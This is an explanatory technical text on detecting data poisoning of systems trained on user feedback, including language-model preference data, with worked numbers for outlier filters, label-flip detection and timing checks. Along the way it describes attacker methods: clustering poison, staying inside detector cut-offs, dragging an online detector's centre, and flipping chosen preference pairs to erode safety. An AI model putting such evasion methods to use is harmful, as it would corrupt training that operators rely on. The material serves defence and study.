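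The test used emails, which a simple model sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and images of handwritten ones and sevens. The email experiment used 200 training examples and another 200 as the trusted set, while the image experiment used 800 for each. The attacker then added malicious examples, up to 20 per cent of the size of the training set, chosen to damage the model as much as possible. The detector measured the distance from each example to its fifth-nearest trusted example. The table gives the share of test examples that the model classified wrongly.

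| Filter | Emails, no attack | Emails, 20% poison | Digits, no attack | Digits, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Cut-off at 99th percentile | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Cut-off at 90th percentile | 11.7% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 7.9% |

With the filter, the attack on the email model had no measurable effect. The filter also did little harm without an attack, even when it discarded about a tenth of the honest examples. But these results are averages, and accuracy on a rare topic could fall a lot without changing them much.

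The best detector also differed between the datasets. A detector that compares the density of examples in different regions did best on the emails and worst on the digits. Paudice and colleagues suspect this is because density is hard to estimate when each example has many features. Each digit had 784 features, compared with 54 for each email. Text embeddings can also have hundreds, so an operator shouldn't assume that a detector that worked on one kind of data will work on another.

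The attacks in this test were easy to detect because the malicious examples did not have to look ordinary. A linear model of this kind is easiest to mislead with extreme examples, so the attack pushed its examples towards the limits of the permitted values. The detector did worse when the attacker could only reverse the labels of real examples. With 20 per cent poison in the email data, the error was 18.0 per cent without the filter and still 14.9 per cent with it.

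Label reversal is closer to what a dishonest voter does. If someone asks the transport assistant "Does the 14 run on Sundays?" and likes the wrong answer, the question is normal and only the label is false, so an outlier test on the question cannot detect it. Dividing the trusted set by label helps little, because passengers like and dislike answers to the same questions.

Recent results on text are mostly discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on crowdsourced training examples. The detectors examined the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together, and a language model also judged the quality of each example. Most of these configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, which were ordinary, on-topic instructions and responses without harmful or garbled text.

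*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which poisoned responses looked less unusual than ordinary ones. Their average perplexity, a measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict, was 7.8, against 14.1 for the ordinary responses. A filter that removed the least predictable text would have started with ordinary responses.

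Another approach is to discard the examples that a model learns worst during training. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on 10,000 examples, of which 1 per cent were poisoned. Discarding half of the data removed 48 per cent of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would have. According to the paper, the method failed because the attack taught the model to refuse certain requests, and refusing is easier to learn than answering.

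The clearest success in flagging unusual inputs comes from *Winter Soldier* (2025), in which a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. However, the researchers had not tried to make those texts look natural.

All four papers concern attackers who write training text. A passenger who votes on the transport assistant's answers writes only the question. The operator's model writes the answer, so it will usually look ordinary. Outlier detection is therefore most useful against attacks that need a strange question, such as the coin prompt. Even then, the attacker can look for a more natural wording with the same effect.

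### Attack inputs designed to look ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how much damage an attacker can do while avoiding outlier detectors. They attacked simple two-label models, each protected by one of five detectors, including the centre, nearest-neighbour and compression tests. Each detector discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of the examples with each label. The attacker added poisoned examples equal to only 3 per cent of the training data, so a detector that ranked them as the most unusual could have removed most or all of them. The attacks still raised the error of a spam filter from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film-review sentiment classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

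One of the attack's two methods was to put the malicious examples close together. These detectors learned what was normal from all the data, including the poison, so malicious examples in a tight cluster counted as each other's neighbours. If six nearly identical questions arrive at once, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is very close, however strange the questions are. A cluster can also influence the compression test, because the detector may treat the cluster's direction as one of the main directions in the data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the models they studied, an attack can be just as effective with only two distinct malicious examples, one for each label, repeated. Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

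Clustering does not get poisoned examples past the centre test, because 3 per cent of the data can hardly move the average. For this test the attacker used the second method, calculating the cut-off and searching for the most damaging examples inside it. The fastest version of the attack took 27 seconds to find examples that raised the spam filter's error to 17 per cent.

Measuring distances only to a trusted set of verified examples defeats the first method, because malicious inputs can't serve as neighbours for one another. The attacker can still use the second method and look for harmful inputs within the cut-off. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes both weaknesses to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data.

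The attack barely affected a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, the same task on which the filter of Paudice and colleagues had worked well. The examples inside the cut-off were too similar to real digits to do much harm. Outlier detection always restricts what an attacker can send, but how much protection this gives depends on the data. An operator can measure this protection by attacking a test copy of its system with inputs designed to pass the filter.

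Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker advantages that few users have. The attacker knew the training data, test data and training method, and could choose any combination of word counts, including ones that no readable sentence would produce. A person might have noticed those examples even though the detectors did not. An ordinary user of the transport assistant knows much less, but can submit questions for weeks and watch which ones seem to have an effect.

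Because harmful inputs can look normal, some researchers instead measure how strongly each example influences a model. *SCOUT* (2025) trains a temporary model to do this, which adds 19 to 32 per cent to training time. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) looks for examples with unusually strong influence on a text summarisation model.

### How an attacker can move the detector

People's questions change over time, so an operator may want to update the detector as well as the model. If the detector learns from the inputs it accepts, an attacker can change what it classifies as normal. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how fast this can happen. Their detector accepts any input within a radius r of the centre and then includes that input in the average that defines the centre.

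Suppose that the detector starts with n = 1,000 honest inputs and that every input it accepts from then on is malicious. The attacker wants to move the centre towards an input that the detector would now reject. The best strategy is to send each input in that direction, just inside the edge of the accepted region, at a distance r from the current centre. Each input moves the centre a little, so the attacker can send the next one slightly further out.

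If the detector keeps all old data, the first malicious input is one of 1,001 and moves the centre by r/1,001. The second moves it by r/1,002, and so on. After i malicious inputs, the centre has moved by

r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)), which is approximately r × ln(1 + i/n).

To move the centre by five radii, the attacker needs ln(1 + i/n) = 5, so i = n(e⁵ − 1), or about 147,000 inputs when n = 1,000. Each new input moves the centre less than the one before because it is averaged with more old data.

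Now suppose the detector keeps only 1,000 inputs' worth of data, and each new input replaces an average old one. The centre then moves by r/1,000 with each input, or r × i/1,000 after i inputs. Moving it five radii takes only 5,000 inputs, about 1/29 as many as before.

Many systems drop their oldest data instead, which is even less safe. The oldest input usually lies behind the moving centre, so removing it pushes the centre further forward. Under the same assumptions, about 2,700 malicious inputs are enough. Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule, meant to preserve variety, that replaces the stored input most similar to the new one. The number of malicious inputs needed still grew only in proportion to the distance.

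These figures describe the worst case, since honest users normally keep sending inputs that pull the centre back. Let ν be the malicious share of new inputs and D the distance the centre has moved. If each new input replaces an average old one, the centre moves on average by (νr − (1 − ν)D)/n per input. It stops moving on average when the two terms in the numerator are equal, at D = r × ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who sends 10 per cent of the inputs can move the centre by only 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it five radii would require sending five-sixths of the inputs.

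That limit holds only if the detector continues to accept honest inputs. Once its centre has moved far enough, the detector will start to reject them, and they will no longer pull the centre back. An attacker may also find it easy to supply a large share of the inputs on a narrow subject. If the transport assistant keeps a separate centre for the night ferry and receives eight honest questions about it in a week, 40 malicious questions make up five-sixths of the total.

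The attacker may not need to move the centre far, either. Kloft and Laskov applied their formula to real web traffic and 20 kinds of hacking attempt. The attempts all lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, and they calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulation of an attempt with a calculated share of 15.2 per cent, the attack failed with 14 per cent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 per cent.

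### Keeping the trusted set up to date

An operator can prevent this drift by keeping the detector's data separate from the model's. The model may train on everything that passes the filter, but an input should enter the detector's trusted set only after someone has verified it. Paudice and colleagues warn that their defence depends on this, because an attacker who can alter the trusted set can also poison the detector.

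A trusted set that never changes gradually goes out of date. When the new tram line opens, staff can verify a sample of the first questions about it, add the honest ones to the trusted set, and score the flagged records again. The sample should include both accepted and flagged questions. If staff verify only the questions that the detector accepted, the trusted set will never include the honest questions that the detector wrongly rejects.

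The operator should also save dated copies of the trusted set and compare the current centre with the centre from a year ago, because comparing it only with last week's could miss a slow attack. A large movement over a year gives staff a reason to read the examples that caused it, but it doesn't prove an attack, since a new tram line can also move the centre.

Kloft and Laskov suggest a safeguard for operators who can't verify every addition and will let the detector update itself. The operator holds new data back, for instance for a day, and checks what share of known honest inputs the updated detector would reject. If that share exceeds a limit (0.5 per cent in their web experiment), the operator stops the updates and restores an earlier version. The check works only if the honest inputs come from a separate, verified source.

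Dropping old votes can help a model recover from an attack, but a detector needs its verified examples to keep its centre from drifting. The operator should therefore keep each verified example for as long as people still ask that kind of question.

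## Flagging labels that contradict other evidence

To catch a false vote on an ordinary question, the operator has to compare the label with other votes on the same target, labels on similar inputs, or the prediction of a model trained on other data.

### Other votes on the same target

The simplest check compares each vote with the rest. Once the operator has grouped the questions into targets and worked out which claim each vote supports, it gives every vote the score

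s = (other votes that support a different claim) / (all other votes on the target)

and flags votes that score above a cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, this amounts to comparing each vote with the majority.

Suppose the transport assistant answers that bus 14 does not run on Sundays. Of the 50 passengers who vote on that answer, 30 like it and 20 dislike it. Each dislike scores 30/49, or 0.61, so the check flags all 20.

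Any estimate of how many of the 50 voters are malicious depends on how often honest voters are right. In Galinkin's museum simulation, honest voters are right 82 per cent of the time and attackers 18 per cent. At those rates, if a share m of the voters is malicious, the share of votes that are right is on average 0.82 − 0.64m. If the answer is correct, 60 per cent of the votes are right, so m is (0.82 − 0.60)/0.64, or 34 per cent. If the question is hard and honest voters are right only 60 per cent of the time, the same count implies no malicious voters. The answer may also be wrong, in which case the likes are the false votes.

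| Is the answer correct? | Honest voters who are right | Implied malicious share | Honest votes among the 20 dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 82% | 34% | About 6 |
| Yes | 60% | 0% | 20 |
| No | 82% | 66% | About 14 |

The count fits all three cases equally well, so the operator cannot tell them apart from these 50 votes alone. Even if the operator knew that the answer was correct and that honest voters were right 82 per cent of the time, chance variation would make 50 votes compatible with a malicious share anywhere from about 13 to 56 per cent.

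A single contradictory vote is weak evidence even on an easy question, because honest mistakes are much more common than attacks. If 0.5 per cent of voters are malicious, their votes against correct answers make up 0.005 × 0.82 of all votes, while honest voters' mistakes make up 0.995 × 0.18, so only 2.2 per cent of the contradictory votes are malicious.

### When attackers outvote honest users

Comparing votes with the majority fails badly when most votes on a target are false. Attackers can cause this without being a majority. Suppose attackers cast a fraction m of the votes and always vote for the false claim, while honest voters are right with probability a. Correct votes then make up a(1 − m) of the total, which falls below one half once m exceeds 1 − 1/(2a). This threshold is 39 per cent when honest voters are right 82 per cent of the time, and 17 per cent when they are right 60 per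 cent of the time.

A handful of votes is enough to mislead the check on a rarely rated target. Suppose eight honest passengers vote on the last departure of the night ferry, seven of them correctly, and an attacker adds 12 false votes. The false claim then leads 13 to seven. The check flags the seven correct votes and passes all 12 malicious ones, which raises the malicious share of the remaining votes from 60 to 92 per cent. On a service that receives a million votes, those 12 are 0.0012 per cent of the total.

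An operator can avoid this by having staff, rather than the majority, decide disputed targets that have few votes. Staff can identify all 13 false votes, including the honest mistake, by checking the ferry timetable once.

### How hard is the question?

An operator cannot look up every answer, so it may try to estimate from the votes which questions are hard. CrowdTruth is a set of formulas for doing this with paid crowd workers. As Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, describe it, each worker's answer becomes a list of zeros and ones, with one position for each option. The cosine similarity of two workers' lists is 1 if both chose the same single option and 0 if they chose different ones. Leaving out a further weight for unclear answer options, the clarity of a question is

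clarity = Σ cos(i, j) Q(i) Q(j) / Σ Q(i) Q(j),

where the sums run over all pairs of workers i and j, and Q is a worker's quality. Quality in turn depends on how well a worker agrees with others, with clear questions counting for more. Because each number depends on the other, the calculation starts with every score at 1 and repeats until the scores settle.

In the first round, a question's clarity is the share of pairs of people who agree on it. It is 0.51 for the bus question, with 30 likes and 20 dislikes, and 0.90 for a question on which 19 people choose one answer and one chooses another. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) uses the second case as an example. The lone dissenter's quality score drops a lot, while workers who split evenly over ten labels on a question lose less.

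An operator could apply the same idea to single votes by multiplying s by the question's clarity. The lone dissenter then scores 0.90 and each dislike of the bus answer only 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.5, the check no longer flags the 20 dislikes. That is the right result if the question is hard, but attackers can also make an easy question look unclear by casting enough false votes, which then score too low to be flagged. Later rounds can correct this only if the attackers' accounts have a poor record on other questions.

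A few verified answers help more. If staff confirm that bus 14 does not run on Sundays, they rule out the case in which 66 per cent of voters are malicious. To learn whether the question is hard, the operator can put it to 20 people it trusts. If at least 15 get it right, honest voters are probably right about 82 per cent of the time. If fewer do, the question is probably hard. With only 20 people, this rule would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time for either kind of question. Even when it is right, the operator can estimate only roughly how many of the voters are malicious. About six of the 20 dislikes would still be honest mistakes, and the operator could not tell from the votes which ones they were.

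### Labels on similar inputs

When a target has few votes, an operator can use the labels of similar targets as evidence. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed a method that finds the k other examples most similar to each training example and the most common label among them. If the share of these neighbours with that label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the method assigns that label to the example. Otherwise the example keeps its own label.

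Suppose k is 5 and η is 0.8. One record supports the claim that bus 14 runs on Sundays. Its five nearest neighbours are differently worded questions about the same bus, which the operator failed to group together, and four of them support the opposite claim. Four out of five meets the 0.8 threshold, so the method changes the first record's label.

The researchers tested relabelling on breast cancer data, spam, and images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 100 training examples at a time. An attacker who knew everything about the system reversed the most damaging 20 per cent of the labels. Without a defence, the simple model's error grew by factors of 2.8 on the cancer data, 4.5 on the spam and 6.0 on the digits. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its level on clean data for the cancer and spam tasks and rose very slightly for the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the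 model slightly worse. A higher η changed fewer labels and gave less protection.

These are much better results than outlier detection achieved against reversed labels. But the attack suited the defence, because it tended to reverse labels deep inside one class, where nearly all the neighbours have a different label. Paudice and colleagues left it to future work to study attackers who try to avoid detection or who work together. They also used a small trusted set to choose k.

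The method makes most of its mistakes where examples with different labels are close together. For example, an honest passenger who knows the holiday timetable may cast a vote on the Easter Sunday question that contradicts all five neighbours.

Relabelling is also riskier than flagging. When attackers control most of the neighbours, relabelling converts honest votes into false ones. On the night ferry, it would change the seven correct votes to match the attacker's claim, raising the number of false votes from 13 to 20. An operator can instead use the same procedure to set a record aside without changing it.

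### A model's prediction

The third comparison checks the label against the prediction of a model trained on other data. If the model gives a probability p that an honest user would choose the observed label, the suspicion score is 1 − p. For star ratings, the score can be the distance between the actual and predicted ratings. When account A gave film 812 five stars and the film site's model predicted 2.5, the score was 2.5. An attacker can lower that score by first giving the account a history of ratings that makes five stars look likely.

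Much chatbot feedback takes the form of preference pairs, in which a person sees two responses and chooses the better one. A reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, can check such a choice by the reward gap

gap = r(chosen response) − r(rejected response),

where r is the reward model's score. A negative gap means that the model ranks the rejected response higher.

A model trained on the feedback it is checking has already learned from the false labels. Training on four-fifths of the feedback and checking the remaining fifth doesn't solve this if the attacker's votes are spread over all five parts. A model trained before the attack, or by somebody else, is safer.

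*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One of the best used a committee of six public reward models and removed a pair when at least four of them ranked the rejected response higher. On Anthropic-HH, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot responses, a language model trained on the cleaned data averaged 7.3 when scored by a separate reward model, compared with 6.0 without cleaning. Removing suspicious pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection about safety, removal raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5, while swapping lowered it to 3.2. The researchers read 50 pairs that the committee had flagged in another collection and found that many had vague prompts, which swapping labels cannot fix, and that some labels were correct.

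These gains show that removing contradictory labels can improve a model, but they provide little evidence about whether it catches attackers. Nobody had planted false labels in the data, and Yeh and Li point out that they could not measure recall or the false-positive rate without known correct labels.

In *RLTHF* (2025), a model's ranking contradicted 25 per cent of the human labels in one collection and 20 per cent in another, which gives a rough idea of the false-positive rate. Swapping those labels improved training, so many were probably mistakes, but presumably honest ones. If a quarter of honest labels contradict the model and 0.5 per cent of all labels are malicious, only about 2 per cent of the flagged labels are malicious, even when the check catches every malicious label.

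### Finding flipped preference labels

A more direct test is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs on purpose and see whether a detector finds them. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. In one experiment they flipped 6.6 per cent of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another 4.2 per cent to favour flattering ones. Their detector estimates how the error on a trusted set V would change if a training record d counted for slightly more:

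influence(d) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d).

Here ∇ℓ(d) describes how the error on the record changes as the model's settings change, ∇L(V) does the same for the trusted set, and H is the curvature of the training error. A large positive value means learning from the record makes the model worse on the trusted set.

The method's ROC-AUC was 0.80 for flips that favoured length and 0.71 for flips that favoured flattery, while distance measures and similar detectors reached about 0.6. On the original data, without planted flips, people checked the 100 labels the method rated most harmful. They judged 47 wrong, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, 13 were wrong. An operator who discarded the 100 labels rated most harmful would therefore lose many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

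As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted examples from a different collection, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.62. The examples also had to show the specific fault. To detect a preference for long responses, Min and colleagues used trusted pairs in which the better response was short. To detect false votes on bus 14 this way, an operator would probably need verified examples about bus 14, and could then compare the votes with the verified answer directly.

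The flips in this experiment imitated biased people, who make the same kind of mistake throughout the data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also relies on such patterns. Its method learns to estimate how likely each pair is to be flipped, and these estimates clearly separated flipped pairs from the rest when the flips depended on features of the pair. A hostile voter with one target may not leave such a pattern.

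Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked inside a reward model instead of only at its scores. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks the first one's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They kept 32 features connected with safety, such as one that responds to harmful or discriminatory content. Each preference pair then received a score:

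score = Φ(chosen)/length − Φ(rejected)/length,

where Φ adds up the activity of the features linked to safe behaviour and subtracts that of the features linked to unsafe behaviour. A low score suggests that the person chose the less safe response.

The researchers removed the lowest-scoring pairs and trained a new reward model on the rest. With 4 per cent of pairs removed, the larger of their two models rose from 94.9 to 96.5 on a safety test. Removing the same share at random gave 94.3. Removing 10 per cent of the lowest-scoring pairs gave 95.8, and the researchers attribute the smaller gain to the loss of rare but informative pairs. Because the experiment used existing data, it did not measure how many deliberately flipped labels the method would detect.

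An attacker can use the same score to choose which pairs to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest scores, the larger model's safety result fell to 75.1, while its general chat result stayed about the same. When they flipped 5 per cent at random, the safety result was 93.9. An operator who tests defences only with random flips will therefore underestimate the danger. However, swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so the cleaning method should discard these flipped pairs first, provided the operator computes the score with a model trained before the attack. The researchers reported the attack and the cleaning as separate experiments, so they did not show whether the cleaning would stop the attack.

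Other harmful flips are much harder to spot. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped 30 per cent of the labels in a preference collection in two ways. Flipping the pairs with the clearest difference in quality left the reward model's signal largely intact, but flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Comparing labels with a model's predictions works least well on close pairs, because the gap between the responses is near zero whichever one the voter chose. Ordinary accuracy tests may also miss the damage. Flipping 10 per cent of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

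Because flipped labels are so hard to identify, some researchers try to limit the harm they do instead. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that at most K labels have been flipped. For a simplified type of language model, they calculate how much flipping each pair's label could change a training step. This value is the same whether or not the label has already been flipped, so it cannot be used to detect flips, but it does show where a flip would do the most harm. The method discards the K pairs with the largest values. Any flips among the remaining N − K pairs can shift the average training step by at most Kδ/(N − K), where N is the original number of pairs and δ is the largest remaining value.

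An operator who expects at most 100 flips among 10,000 pairs therefore discards 1 per cent of the data, even if no attack takes place. A gentler version gives those pairs less weight instead. The guarantee applies only to the simplified models, and Yang and colleagues describe their tests on small, more realistic models as preliminary.

### Taste and honest disagreement

All these methods work best when each question has one right answer, and most film ratings don't have one. Suppose 80 viewers give a horror film five stars and 20 give it one star, all honestly. The average is 4.2. A filter that removes votes against the majority raises it to 5, which is what a push attack would aim for.

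The same problem arises when paid workers judge subjective material. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), using a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations and a survey of crowd workers. Earlier checks had identified the spammers in both, who made up 15 and 19 per cent of the participants. The filters were CrowdTruth, average agreement with other participants, and MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed with others instead of spammers. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent of participants on such tasks.

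The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. When that answer was also the most common one, they agreed with the majority more often than many honest participants. Spammers want to be paid for little work, so an attacker may behave differently. But the filters would also tend to miss an attacker who mostly votes with the majority.

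An operator can limit the damage by deciding whether each target has a checkable answer. Whether a bus runs on Sunday can be checked, so a vote that contradicts the verified timetable is good evidence of a false label, though not of malice. The quality of a horror film is a matter of taste, so a contradictory rating should be treated as weak evidence unless the timing or the accounts also look suspicious. Many chatbot votes mix fact and preference. A passenger may downvote a correct "No" because it is curt or because they hoped the bus would run. Letting users say whether an answer was wrong or merely unhelpful would separate some of these votes, although attackers can choose "wrong" too.

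Asking people to confirm a suspicious vote is a weak check. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it and asked for their reasons. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. They also agreed with the existing labels on those pairs only 56 per cent of the time, so on this kind of material an honest voter will contradict the existing label nearly half the time.

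The honest users most at risk of being flagged are those with good reasons to disagree, such as viewers with minority tastes, specialists who correct a common misconception, and local passengers who know an exception to the timetable. The first people to report a change are especially at risk. If bus 14 starts running on Sundays in April, the first five passengers to vote for the new answer may contradict 30 honest votes from March that were correct at the time. Before flagging those five, the operator should check whether the facts have changed and, if so, compare the new votes only with others cast since the change.

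## Flagging bursts and other changes over time

If forty accounts give film 812 five stars on the same evening, each rating may look normal, because many honest viewers love the film and its other ratings are too mixed for a five-star rating to stand out. But if the film usually gets 20 ratings a day, the extra forty triple that to 60. A timing check looks for changes like this in the number of votes on a target or in their labels.

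### Counting votes against an expected rate

The operator estimates how many votes a target should receive in a period and flags the target if the actual count is very unlikely. If votes arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the chance of exactly k votes in a day follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The standard deviation is √λ, so a target that averages 20 votes a day gets between 11 and 29 on most days.

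Suppose the operator flags any such target that gets at least 35 votes in a day. Without an attack, a target reaches that threshold on 0.15 per cent of days, which across 100,000 targets makes about 150 false alarms a day. A threshold of 40 votes reduces them to about five. Either threshold would almost certainly catch the forty false ratings of film 812.

Neither threshold works well against an attacker who adds only five votes a day. At the lower threshold, each day of the attack has a 3.4 per cent chance of raising an alarm, so the first alarm comes after 30 days on average, when the attacker has cast about 150 votes. At the higher threshold, it comes after about 290 days on average.

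Small attacks are easier to see if the operator counts each label separately. If the 20 daily votes are 16 likes and four dislikes, five extra dislikes are 1.1 standard deviations of the total count but 2.5 standard deviations of the dislike count.

The expected rate should change with the number of people who see the target. If 4 per cent of the viewers who see film 812 rate it, the operator should expect 20 ratings from 500 showings, and 400 on a day when the home page shows the film 10,000 times. The operator should count only the showings it chose itself, because attackers who open the film's page through a link would otherwise raise the expected number of ratings along with the actual number.

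Counting votes helps least with rare questions. A question that averages one vote a week gets three in one day by chance only about once in 2,300 days, but among 100,000 such questions this happens about 44 times a day. The operator therefore has to rely more on verified answers for rare questions.

### Changes in the average and the spread

An attack can also change the mix of labels. Suppose film 812 gets 20 ratings a day, four at each level from one star to five. Their average is 3. A common measure of their spread is the entropy,

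H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of ratings at each level. Entropy is zero when every rating is the same and 2.32 when all five levels are equally common. Forty false five-star ratings raise the average to 4.33 and lower the entropy to 1.37. An attack can also increase the spread, for example when one-star ratings arrive for a film that nearly everyone loves, so the operator should look for changes in both directions.

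Small attacks are hard to detect here too. Five false five-star ratings raise the average to 3.4 and lower the entropy to 2.22, which is within the range of an ordinary day.

Attackers can also avoid the top and bottom ratings, which Yang (2015) calls a grey attack in *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. An attacker who gives film 812 four stars still raises its average, and a filter that looks only for five-star ratings will miss the attack.

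### Choosing the window

Both kinds of check depend on the window, the period over which the operator counts votes. A fixed window, such as a calendar day, can split an attack. If 40 false votes arrive between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., each day's count may include only 20 of them. Shorter windows split attacks into more parts, while longer ones mix the false votes with more honest ones.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals*, tested a 2006 method by Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues that calculates the average and the entropy in fixed windows. ("Shilling" is another name for push and nuke attacks.) In nuke attacks, the version based on the average detected 98 per cent of the fake ratings when there were ten, but only 59 per cent when there were 50. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to larger attacks spreading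 over several windows.

Their own method adapts the windows to the data. It splits a film's history at the longest gap between consecutive ratings, then splits each piece the same way. It stops splitting a piece when the longest and shortest gaps differ by less than about 23 minutes, or when the piece has no more than ten gaps. If film 812 gets one rating on Monday, one on Tuesday and forty within ten minutes on Wednesday, the forty stay in one window.

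The method then compares every pair of windows using a modified t-test. An ordinary t-test measures whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. The modified version also gives a higher score to a window with more ratings, so the 95 per cent boundary no longer has its usual meaning. The method treats a window as suspicious if it differs from unusually many others and its ratings are more numerous and closer together than average. In a push attack, it discards the ratings below the window's average and flags the rest.

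The researchers added fake ratings to a public collection of 100,000 film ratings:

| Attack | Recall with 10 fake ratings | Recall with 50 fake ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 96.5% | About 99% |
| Nuke | 90.5% | 97% |

The false-positive rate was at most about 2.8 per cent. If the rate is the same for films that nobody is attacking, a film site would lose up to about 28,000 of every million honest ratings.

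These attacks were also easy to detect. The gaps between fake ratings never exceeded 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), and the researchers left out films with fewer than ten ratings. An attacker who waited a few hours between votes, at irregular intervals, would probably spread them over many windows. Honest activity can also hide an attack. While adjusting the method, the researchers added 50 fake ratings to each film. The method detected all of them on films with few ratings over a short life, but only 82 to 84 per cent on films that many people had rated in a short time.

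*A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a second detector, which uses fixed four-day blocks but predicts what each block should contain. A Kalman filter repeatedly predicts the next value in a series, then corrects its estimate using the value that arrives. This one predicts a film's running total of stars by assuming that new ratings will have the same average as old ones. It calculates how far the total and the average new rating each deviate from the prediction, and raises an alarm only if both deviations are abnormally high.

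Suppose a film has 100 ratings with an average of 3, or 300 stars altogether. Three different blocks could follow:

| New block | Predicted total | Actual total | Total deviation | Deviation per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest five-star rating | 303 | 305 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 honest ratings averaging 3.1 | 900 | 920 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Ten honest ratings averaging 3, ten false five-star ratings | 360 | 380 | 20 | 1 |

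The first block has a large deviation per rating and the second has a large total deviation. Only the third is high on both measures, so requiring both to be abnormal prevents some false alarms.

The detector then flags every account that gave the film five stars in that block, including honest ones. Its precision generally stayed above 80 per cent, but it did worse on small attacks in which the fake accounts also gave top ratings to a popular film. Because it flags only accounts that gave the highest rating, it would also miss a grey attack.

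A recent successor, *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026), describes a neural network that uses the text of reviews, the connections between accounts and items, and the time gaps between each account's reviews. The network takes the natural logarithm of each gap in seconds, which turns a minute into 4.1 and a week into 13.3, so that the longest gaps do not outweigh the rest.

The paper's excellent reported results are inconsistent. In the best case, the recall is 94.9 per cent, the false-positive rate is 3.2 per cent and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) is 0.924. The experiments used at most five fake accounts per 100 genuine ones. At that share, the recall and false-positive rate give a precision of about 60 per cent and an F1 of only 0.73. For each attack, the average false-positive rate is also identical to three decimal places on four very different datasets.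 Unless the test data contained a much larger share of fake accounts than the paper states, these results are not reliable evidence that the method works.

### Slow attacks

To catch an attacker who adds five votes a day, the operator needs a test that remembers earlier days. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become large. Each day it updates a score,

S = max(0, yesterday's S + x − k),

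where x is the day's number of votes and k is a reference value. The score rises on days with more than k votes and falls on days with fewer, but never below zero. When it reaches an alarm level h, the operator investigates.

Suppose a target normally gets 20 votes a day and the operator wants to detect an increase to 25. The usual reference value is halfway between them, at 22.5. With an alarm level of 20, the first eight days of an attack might look like this:

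| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 24 | 27 | 22 | 26 | 25 | 23 | 28 | 25 |
| Score | 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 9 | 11.5 | 12 | 17.5 | 20 |

No day has more than 28 votes, which is within the normal range for this target, but the score reaches the alarm level on day 8. By then the attacker has cast about 40 votes. The last day the score was zero roughly marks when the attack began, so the operator knows which records to examine. If the operator retrains the model every day, some of those records have already influenced it.

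The score also rises by chance when there is no attack. A formula known as Siegmund's approximation estimates the average number of days before an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = (μ − k)/σ and b = h/σ + 1.166.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the daily number of votes. Without an attack, μ is 20 and σ is √20, or 4.47, so Δ is −0.56 and b is 5.64. The formula gives about 860 days between false alarms on one target, or about 116 false alarms a day on 100,000 targets. That is slightly fewer than with the daily threshold of 35 votes, which took 30 days to detect the same attack.

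A higher alarm level reduces false alarms a great deal and delays detection much less:

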